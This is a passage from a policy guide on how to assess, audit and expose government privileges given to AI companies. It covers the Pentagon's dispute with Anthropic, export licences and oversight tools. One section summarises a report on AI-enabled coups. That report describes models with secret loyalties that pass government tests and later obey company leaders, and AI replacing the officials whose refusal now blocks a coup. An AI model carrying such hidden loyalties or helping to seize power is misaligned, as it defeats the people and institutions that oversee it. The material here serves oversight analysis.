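If everyone else has a model that can do ten-hour tasks, the favoured company has one that can do twelve-hour tasks. The first GPT-5.6 partners had a head start of about two weeks, so by the same calculation their model could do tasks roughly 1.1 times as long as everyone else's could.

These factors are calculated as if models improved smoothly, but models improve in jumps. The actual lead over a company left off the list depends on the best other model that company can use. If the restricted model handles 20-hour tasks and the best alternative handles ten-hour ones, the lead is a factor of two for those 30 days. There is no lead if another laboratory sells an equally good model to any customer.

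The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would leave the 30-day factor at about 1.2. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

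A factor of 1.2 is harder to interpret in practice, because the same factor may represent more progress in one year than in another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

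It also doesn't mean 20% more customers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs are messier, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks. Customers also care about price, reliability and the contracts they have already signed.

Two security firms with the same 30-day lead could get very different results from it. One might sign 20 clients to three-year contracts at $500,000 a year, worth $30 million in total, while the other spends the month on internal trials and signs nobody. To estimate the effect on the market, a researcher would compare the contracts each firm signed during the 30 days with those it signed in earlier months and those its rivals signed, and check how long the contracts run.

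### A security approval that only one supplier holds

The only approved supplier on a classified network earns money from its contract and may earn more later if switching suppliers would be costly for the agency.

Suppose the contract pays $10 million a year for two years, so the direct revenue is $20 million. By the time it ends, a rival with an equally good product has also won approval. Moving to the rival would cost the agency:

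| Task | Cost (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding and retesting 40 applications at $400,000 each | $16 million |
| Retraining 5,000 employees at $1,000 each | $5 million |
| Running both systems for six months | $5 million |
| Total | $26 million |

If the next contract lasts five years, the first supplier can charge up to $5.2 million a year more than its rival before the agency would save money by switching. The extra charges could total $26 million, which is more than the first contract's entire revenue, and nearly all of it would be profit. A company might therefore accept a loss on the first contract.

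The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If no rival has approval when the contract ends, the agency cannot switch suppliers, and the current one can ask for even more. If the agency designed its applications to work with any company's model, most of the $16 million disappears, and the supplier can add only about $2 million a year.

An auditor can ask the agency for a list of the applications, an estimate of what it would cost to move them, and how long a second supplier would need to get approval. Any agency that replaced Claude after President Trump's order of February 2026 should have real figures.

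### What happens when companies lose access

Readers can compare the chip calculation with what Chinese developers expect to lose under the November 2026 rule on remote access. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people told The Business Times that the company expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power.

A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moonshot's customers would therefore be using a model that is three months older on average than before, and up to six months older just before a release. This assumes that each new model is as advanced for its date as it would have been on the old schedule, which might not be true if Moonshot has less computing power.

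Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and it assumes the company loses all overseas access. The rule requires a licence only above a threshold, so Moonshot may keep some of its rented chips.

The case of another Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one rule. Z.AI missed its November date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which had made it harder to train on their models' answers. The chip rule could delay the model further, into early 2027 or beyond. An analyst who attributed the whole delay to the chip rule would wrongly count the effect of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own defences as an effect of government policy.

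Z.AI also found a partial substitute. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If so, the restriction helps Z.AI's American rivals less than one would estimate by counting chips.

A comparison between companies could separate these causes. Suppose Moonshot's interval grows from six months to twelve, while the interval for a Chinese developer that never rented chips abroad grows from six to eight. Both face the same defences against distillation, so the loss of overseas chips would explain about four of Moonshot's six extra months. The two companies would need to be similar in other ways, and with only two of them, one failed training run could distort the estimate.

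### Studies of government contracts

Economists have made comparisons like this across many firms. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Some agencies could collect far more surveillance video than others, so their contracts gave the winning companies much more data. The economists used a "triple-differences" design, which compares changes over time between groups to remove trends they share.

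Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor contracts. Both groups had a government customer, so a contract alone cannot explain the difference. Beraja and colleagues argue that data and trained algorithms can serve both government and commercial purposes. The data from a contract may therefore be worth more to an AI company than the payment.

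*Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) matched Brazil's federal contracts for ordinary purchases from 2004 to 2010 with employment records. It compared firms that won contracts with firms that bid and lost, to avoid crediting the contracts with growth that the winners might have had anyway. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter. The effect lasted well beyond the contract, partly because winners went on to win more auctions and enter other markets.

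In another summary of the research, Ferraz reports that government sales did not displace private ones and that firms did not come to depend on the contracts. This is some evidence against dependence, but the firms were small and medium-sized businesses, and an AI company that builds a product for one classified network has fewer other buyers for it.

Neither study covers export licences, security clearances or the largest AI developers. An effect of 2.2 percentage points would also be hard to detect in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose spending on computing power is growing three- and fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. An ordinary contract probably matters less to them than data, approvals or permission to sell abroad.

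### Common errors

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company has won a $200 million defence contract. A more careful estimate of its value might look like this:

| Step | Amount (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Announced ceiling | $200 million |
| What the agency pays over two years | $30 million |
| Minus sales the company would have made to the agency anyway | −$10 million |
| Extra revenue | $20 million |
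| Profit on that revenue, at 40% before compliance costs | $8 million |
| Minus cleared staff, secure buildings and audits | −$5 million |
| Gain over two years | $3 million |

Replacing the ceiling with actual payments changes the estimate most. Compliance costs of $5 million then take more than half of the remaining profit. If they were $9 million, the company would lose money on the contract and would need another reason to want it, such as the cost to the agency of switching suppliers later.

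Subtracting the sales a company would have made anyway keeps the analyst from crediting the state with a lead the company already had. Analysts can make the same mistake about whole countries. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023. If the gap is nine months in late 2027 and would otherwise have stayed at seven, the November 2026 rule accounts for about two of those months at most. Earlier chip controls may explain part of the other seven, but that needs a separate estimate.

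Multiplying the $3 million by five to get a ten-year figure would also be wrong, because rivals may win approval in the meantime. Leads in model access can disappear even sooner. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI. With a gap that long, a company left off a list in January could probably download something comparable by August. The favoured company would then keep only what it had gained during those months, such as fixes to its own systems or long contracts with customers.

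## How to judge whether a company's power can be checked

Power is the ability to get one's way when others object, and a valuable privilege does not always give a company that ability. A firm that wins a year of free time on a government supercomputer may save millions of dollars, but it cannot make officials do anything, and a rival can apply for the time next year. The firm would have power if an air-traffic agency could not operate without its model and the firm threatened to withdraw it unless officials dropped an inquiry.

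After estimating what a privilege is worth, an investigator should ask what the company could refuse to do and how long the government would need to replace it. The investigator should then ask the four accountability questions about both the company's use of its position and the officials who favour or punish it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented test is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026. Much of the evidence is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

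US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar clause be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

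The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, restrictions on those uses would barely have limited what the Pentagon wanted to do, and the real disagreement was about who decides what the restrictions cover. For example, if an agency bought the phone-location records of a million Americans and asked Claude to build a profile of each person, government lawyers might call that lawful analysis, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the lawyers' view would prevail unless a court or Congress stepped in.

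Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

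#### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The clauses it published largely tied those limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said it would also keep the models on cloud servers, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo, Amodei called such safeguards "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor's contract from outside.

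Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April, with wording against the same two uses but no veto for Google over lawful decisions.

Under these contracts, the Pentagon can loosen any limit tied to its policy on autonomous weapons by relaxing that policy. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it.

#### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

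| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
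| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The different wording explains part of the conflict, because it is harder to call an American supplier "an adversary" than "any person". The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, but the appeals court rejected that claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

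The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, namely Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicts that the full appeals court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request for a rehearing was still pending in November.

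### Was a private firm limiting an elected government?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut the Pentagon's budget, but the public does not elect Anthropic's directors. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product may support, it has some influence over military policy without answering to voters.

The strongest evidence for this reading comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. He stated in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An officer facing incoming missiles may not have time for such a call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

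The government's technical argument was weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. The government did not dispute the evidence and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

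The government's case relied on the possibility that Anthropic might hide a restriction in its next model. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but the tests might miss a behaviour that appears only in a rare battlefield situation. The appeals court found the Pentagon's fear of such changes reasonable. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

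A supplier that openly says what it will not sell also leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's restriction would have been closer to a veto if Claude had been the only suitable model, or if Anthropic had kept the restriction secret until the Pentagon depended on Claude.

### Was the executive punishing a supplier?

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, but the government did much more than change vendors. Trump's ban also covered agencies with no military role. Under Hegseth's ban on contractors, a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either Claude or its Army sales. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

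The timing also suggests punishment. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Section 3252 requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated that conclusion in his letter, but nothing in the file describes the alternatives the Pentagon considered. Anthropic got no chance to answer the allegations beforehand, even though it could have quickly corrected the mistake about remote access. Michael also wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

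Lin cited the government's other dealings with the company as evidence that it did not believe its own warning. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The Mythos talks are weaker evidence than the email, because a government may need to study a powerful model even if it distrusts the developer. But it is hard to see why Michael would try to sign a contract with a company he thought might sabotage the armed forces.

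The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. Its application depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop subversion by deception. She warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

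Her warning matters to suppliers that have nothing to do with AI weapons. Suppose a satellite company's contract lets the Pentagon use its images for navigation but not for targeting, and the Pentagon later wants to use them for targeting too. If the company can block that use, it might count as a supply-chain risk, even though the Pentagon agreed to the limit when it signed the contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

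The evidence supports letting the Pentagon stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms, but offers little support for banning Claude at civilian agencies or in contractors' unrelated work.

### The four questions for each side

The Pentagon could read Anthropic's restrictions in the contract and test each model, though it could not see everything that training had put into it. Amodei explained the reasons for the restrictions in detail by email. The Pentagon could not rewrite the restrictions, but it could penalise the company by taking its business elsewhere. These checks worked because other suppliers were available. With only one, the Pentagon would have had the same information but no practical way to act on it.

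The public could see Hegseth's announcement but not the memo behind it, which Anthropic obtained only by suing. He notified congressional committees, as the law required, but did not tell them in his letters what milder measures he had considered. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the orders after 27 days. In Washington, the court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, so that designation stayed in force for more than six months before a ruling. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court can cancel an unlawful order, but Hegseth faced no personal penalty in either case.

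Anthropic could afford this fight because it had many commercial customers and its revenue grew during the spring. A start-up that earned 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon might have accepted the clause on 27 February or gone bankrupt before the first hearing. When judging whether officials are accountable to a supplier, it therefore helps to check how many months the supplier could survive without their contracts.

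### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if such checks failed completely. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep ministries running. Each of them can refuse. The authors argue that very capable AI could remove this protection in three ways:

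- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to the head of state.
- The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models, which would then pass the government's tests and later obey those leaders.
- A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The paper proposes that developers forbid their models to help with a coup, have them audited for secret loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments adopt rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several suppliers.

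Both sides in the Pentagon dispute could cite this argument. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is the kind of limit that could stop a president from turning AI against citizens. The Pentagon's fear of hidden changes is a mild form of the worry about secret loyalties. A ban that only the company enforces protects the public from officials but not from the company's own leaders, so the authors also want outside audits.

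No one has used AI to carry out a coup in this way, so the case rests on reasoning about future AI. It depends on whether AI can replace the people whose refusal to take part now stops a coup, and on whether one group can get far enough ahead of everyone else. The second condition is easier to monitor. Epoch AI found that the best closed models lead downloadable ones by about four months, but this figure understates the risk if companies keep stronger models to themselves. An overseer would want to know who has access to the best unreleased model and how far ahead it is of anything that legislators, courts and rival companies can use.

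Sharing access to a model increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. A legislature or court could reduce that risk by using the model on a secure government system without receiving a copy of its weights.

### Fragmented access and capture

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the danger of each AI company deciding separately who gets early or restricted access to its models, while governments negotiate with one company at a time. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for different levels of access, such as vetting experts before giving them a model with fewer safeguards. It objects to the lack of published criteria and of any appeal for those left out.

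It contrasts the US framework with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published powers to request information and evaluate models. A company can read those powers in advance and argue that a particular request exceeds them, whereas it is much harder to argue that an official has misapplied a secret threshold.

RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments shape what companies sell, the reverse of the usual meaning, in which a regulator serves the industry. It argues that a company facing the government alone has little power to refuse a request, especially after being designated a supply-chain risk. A common standard would let all the companies resist together. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request soon after the June export letters, which fits this argument. Anthropic's lawsuit is evidence against it, but few companies could take the same risk.

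RUSI also sees an incentive for companies to cooperate, because giving the government early access can help them win contracts and keep competitors out. The result may be regulatory capture, in which officials come to rely on a few companies' products and advice and then find it difficult to regulate them. If the government owned shares in those companies, it would also have a financial reason to go easy on them.

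A single decision that helps a company may also be good policy, so better evidence of capture comes from a series of decisions in which the agency's duty and the company's interest conflict. Suppose an agency's experts recommend stricter conditions in ten cases, and senior officials drop those conditions in nine of them after meeting the company. An inspector would then check the reasons recorded in those nine cases against the outcomes of similar requests from smaller companies. Capture would be more likely if the smaller companies nearly always failed. If they succeeded just as often, the agency's experts might simply have been cautious.

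### Rule-of-law tests

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the June export letter to Anthropic by four principles of the rule of law. They also suit the Pentagon's actions:

- Publicity means that people can know the rules they must follow. Trump and Hegseth announced their bans publicly, but the evidence behind them came out only in court.
- Prospectivity means that people can adjust their conduct before a rule applies to them. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days' notice, after the Pentagon had accepted its restrictions for about two years.
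- Legality means that officials act only where they have clear authority. Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under two laws.
- Generality means that the government treats like cases alike. The Pentagon punished Anthropic but signed a contract with OpenAI, which said it had similar red lines.

Cato's objection to the June letter was strongest on generality, because other companies also sold models with advanced cyber abilities. The objection applies less clearly to the Pentagon's case, because officials could say that Anthropic alone insisted on restrictions stricter than the law. That justifies treating Anthropic differently as a supplier, but it does not explain why its models were safe enough for a new contract on 4 March yet too dangerous for any civilian agency.

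Generality also has limits as a test. A government could pass it by restricting every company, which might be worse for the public than restricting one. Some actions also properly concern a single firm, such as a warning about a particular spy or a flaw in one model. In those cases, officials can still show that they applied a general standard and would have acted the same way against any other company in the same situation.

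### The security case for a few vetted firms

The Pentagon has good reasons to work closely with a few AI companies. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and each new model needs testing before it can run on military systems. If testing one model takes a team of 20 people three months, 30 suppliers with two new models a year would need 300 full-time testers, while three suppliers would need 30. Each additional company also gives foreign spies more people to recruit. An official who knows three companies well may notice a problem that an official overseeing 30 would miss.

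The Pentagon needs enough suppliers to replace any one of them. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how long a replacement can take even when rivals are available. Officials with alternatives are also less likely to treat a refusal as an attack.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, proposes another solution: governments could use models with downloadable weights. A company cannot withdraw a model that is already on the government's own computers. This would protect the Pentagon if a supplier changed its terms, but perhaps less than it seems, because Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems either. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic mainly for the next model. It would still depend on someone to release better downloadable models, and would have to accept that these trail the best closed models by some months.

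The security case supports strict vetting and a short list of suppliers. It does not require secrecy about how a company can join the list, or justify punishing a supplier for criticising officials. A congressional committee could review the vetting standard in private, and officials could tell a company that failed which requirement it had not met, without showing it any intelligence.

### Do export favours buy compliance?

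The government can also use an export privilege to get something it could not easily order. The Clinton administration tried this with encryption in the 1990s. At the time, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and they could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try.

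From January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, which gave an attacker 65,536 times as many keys to try as 40-bit keys did. In return, a company had to file a plan to build and sell products with "key recovery", a system that stores a way to retrieve the key so that police with legal authority can read the message. The government reviewed each company's progress every six months and could refuse to renew its export permission. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

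Dozens of companies filed plans, and IBM led an industry alliance to develop key recovery, but it never became common in ordinary software. The policy also had less effect than the number of plans suggests, because some businesses wanted key recovery anyway, to open files that a departing employee had locked.

The policy failed partly because the favour lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. This gave customers good reason to want longer keys, which foreign companies could sell. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

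In a 1997 report, eleven leading cryptographers warned that key recovery would be expensive and that its stored keys would attract thieves. Privacy groups and software companies fought the export controls in Congress and the courts. In September 1998, the administration announced that it would no longer require key recovery plans for exporting 56-bit products. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review.

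The policy got companies to make promises but produced little of what the government wanted, because filing a plan cost companies little and selling a product that customers disliked was expensive. By the time officials could tell whether the companies would keep their promises, the permission was worth much less to the companies.

Officials have more leverage over AI companies today. Few foreign chips can replace Nvidia's best products, and in June 2026 Anthropic made new security commitments within 18 days of losing permission to serve foreign users. But officials may still get less than they announce. Nvidia, for example, never paid the announced 15% of its H20 revenue. To find out whether a favour led a company to comply, an investigator should look for the system, payment or access the company delivered, and ask whether the company would have provided it without the favour.

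### Rating three privileges

The table applies the four questions to a chip exemption, a model access list and a defence contract. "Strong" means someone outside the deal can use the check in time to affect the outcome. "Partial" means the check covers only some of the people involved or takes effect late, and "weak" means outsiders cannot rely on it.

The ratings don't measure whether the privilege was a good idea. The contract scores best partly because Anthropic sued, which made the Pentagon's file public. The exemption scores poorly on reversal because ECRA excludes most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

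| Question | Exemption for American-owned data centres (November 2026) | Annex A list for Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Pentagon agreement with Anthropic (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Partial: the headquarters test is public, but BIS has not promised to publish the shipment reports | Weak: the names and criteria are not public | Partial: contract records can show the money, but most terms came out through the dispute |
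| Who can demand reasons? | Partial: anyone can comment on the rule, but only after it took effect | Weak: organisations left off had no right to an explanation | Partial: a court obtained the Pentagon's reasons, but only after it had acted |
| Who can reverse it? | Weak: BIS can change the rule, but a rival has little chance in court | Weak: the Commerce Secretary could change the list, but those left off had to rely on Anthropic to apply for them | Strong: the Pentagon can change suppliers, and Anthropic got one court to suspend the wider bans within a month |
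| Who can penalise misuse? | Partial: BIS can fine exporters, but no similar penalty applies to officials | Partial: BIS can penalise Anthropic, but no similar penalty applies to officials | Partial: the Pentagon can end the agreement and courts can cancel unlawful orders, but officials face no personal penalty |

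## How to make privileges visible to legislatures, auditors and the public

Different people have a legal right to see different records of the same privilege. BIS will normally refuse to give a journalist a copy of a chip licence, but it must give one to the head of the relevant congressional committee. An investigator can therefore save months by finding out who may see a record before requesting it.

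### Who may see an export licence

ECRA's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold nearly everything in a licence file from the public, including the application, the licence, the decision and related information. The clause also covers requests for advice on classifying a product and evidence from investigations. BIS can release any of this only if the Secretary of Commerce decides that doing so is in the national interest.

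Congress has a separate right of access. The chair or ranking member (the minority party's leader) of a committee that oversees export controls can request any of this information, so a party can still get the files after losing its majority. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both ranking members, used this right to ask about Nvidia's H200 licences. The Office of Representative Meeks says the right covers a licence's conditions and the evidence behind the decision, so a request should name both.

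Members may not publish confidential information from these files unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made that decision on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), credits the chairman, but Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the members voted.

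The records showed that companies had applied to sell about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). The public saw the figures six months late. Some members of Congress had seen similar information earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

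ECRA also requires the President to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees before amending the EAR, and to explain the intent and rationale of each change. A committee investigating the November 2026 exclusion for American-owned data centres could start with that explanation, which may show why officials based the exclusion on where a company is headquartered.

### The 2025 reporting law

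The export-licence law of August 2025 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send Congress licensing information every year without waiting for a request. Congress could already request this information, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. The annual requirement helps most when neither party's committee leader wants to confront the Commerce Department.

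Besides the licence details described earlier, the report must give the date, place and result of each end-use check, which is an inspection to see whether a buyer is using goods as promised. The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) keeps the details of individual applications and checks confidential, but not aggregate statistics on applications. So a journalist can ask BIS for the totals even if the agency refuses to name any company.

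The law covers only companies that are both on certain BIS lists and in arms-embargoed countries. The report therefore omits licences for buyers that are only on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. It also omits the licences for G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, because neither country is under a US arms embargo.

BIS also affects how much it must report, because it helps decide which companies go on the lists. Meeks complained in July 2026 that the department had added no Chinese company to an export-control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

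The first report was due by 19 August 2026. No announcement of its delivery has been found. The duty depends on "the availability of appropriations", so BIS could blame a missed deadline on a lack of money. A member of either committee can find out whether the report arrived by asking the committee's clerk.

### Other ways to get information

It makes sense to start with the sources that are quick and need nobody's permission:

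| Instrument | What it can reach | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending databases | Contracts, grants and loans | Days or weeks, but 90 days for most Pentagon contract data |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Agency records that no exemption covers | 20 working days by law, often many months in practice |
| Lobbying reports | A company's lobbying costs, subjects and the agencies contacted | 20 days after each quarter ends |
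| Officials' financial disclosures | Investments and trades, in broad ranges of value | A year for investments, up to 45 days for trades |
| Congressional letters and subpoenas | Documents and testimony from agencies and companies | Weeks for a willing witness, sometimes years if a court must decide |
| Inspectors general | The records of one agency | Several months to more than a year |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records from several agencies, including licence files | Often about a year |
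| Protected whistleblowing | Whatever an insider knows | Unpredictable |

**Spending databases** are useful only when a privilege involves a payment. The Pentagon published a contract notice for its agreement with OpenAI, but no such notice exists for a chip exemption or a place on a model access list.

**Freedom-of-information requests** may fail because agencies can withhold classified records, trade secrets, internal deliberations and anything that another statute, such as ECRA, makes confidential. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department withhold licence records from a research group under an older export law with a similar confidentiality clause, even though that law had lapsed for a time.

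A better request is for officials' calendars, visitor logs and correspondence with a company's lobbyists. BIS may still argue that an email about an application belongs to the licence file. The choice of agency also matters. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 chip rule, but of the two, only the Treasury is subject to the freedom-of-information law.

**Lobbying reports** show how much a company spends on lobbying, and sometimes a sudden change in that spending. Filings published in January 2025 showed that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The reports name the agencies that a company's lobbyists contacted, but not the officials. They also leave out many of the most important conversations, because an executive who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist. For example,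 Jensen Huang could negotiate a percentage of Nvidia's revenue with President Trump without either man's name appearing in a report.

**Financial disclosures** can reveal officials' share trades. International Business Times reported in November 2026 that a new filing showed purchases of Nvidia shares by Trump, and that the White House said he had not directed the trades. A researcher can compare the dates of these trades with the dates of licence decisions. A match would justify further questions, but it would not show that the official knew about the trade.

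**Congressional letters** have no legal force unless a statute such as ECRA supports them. They work better when the sender can follow up with a subpoena, which usually requires the majority's support. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the chairs who wanted to question Huang threatened to subpoena him on 12 November. Five days later, the committees announced that he had agreed to appear. Testimony also has limits. The 253-page record of his interview contains 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Emails and meeting notes may fill those gaps.

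**Inspectors general** work inside agencies but report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can see records that outsiders cannot, though the White House may still block their access to information. In April 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion that Amazon said it had lost to Microsoft because of Trump's hostility. The inspector found no sign that senior officials had pressured the staff who chose Microsoft. But Pentagon lawyers had told witnesses not to answer questions about conversations with the White House, so the inspector could not rule out White House influence.

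The independence of inspectors general has also become less secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including those at the Defense and State Departments. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

**The GAO** mostly works at the request of Congress, so an outsider has to persuade a committee to request a review. ECRA gives the GAO access to licence files, but it may pass confidential details only to Congress. Its reviews cover narrow questions. For example, GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) examined how a federal lender monitors exports with both civilian and military uses. The bank was not monitoring any such exports in August 2026 because borrowers had repaid all the loans involved. A committee could ask the GAO how often BIS approved chip licences over another agency's objection, and whether BIS treated large and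 small exporters alike.

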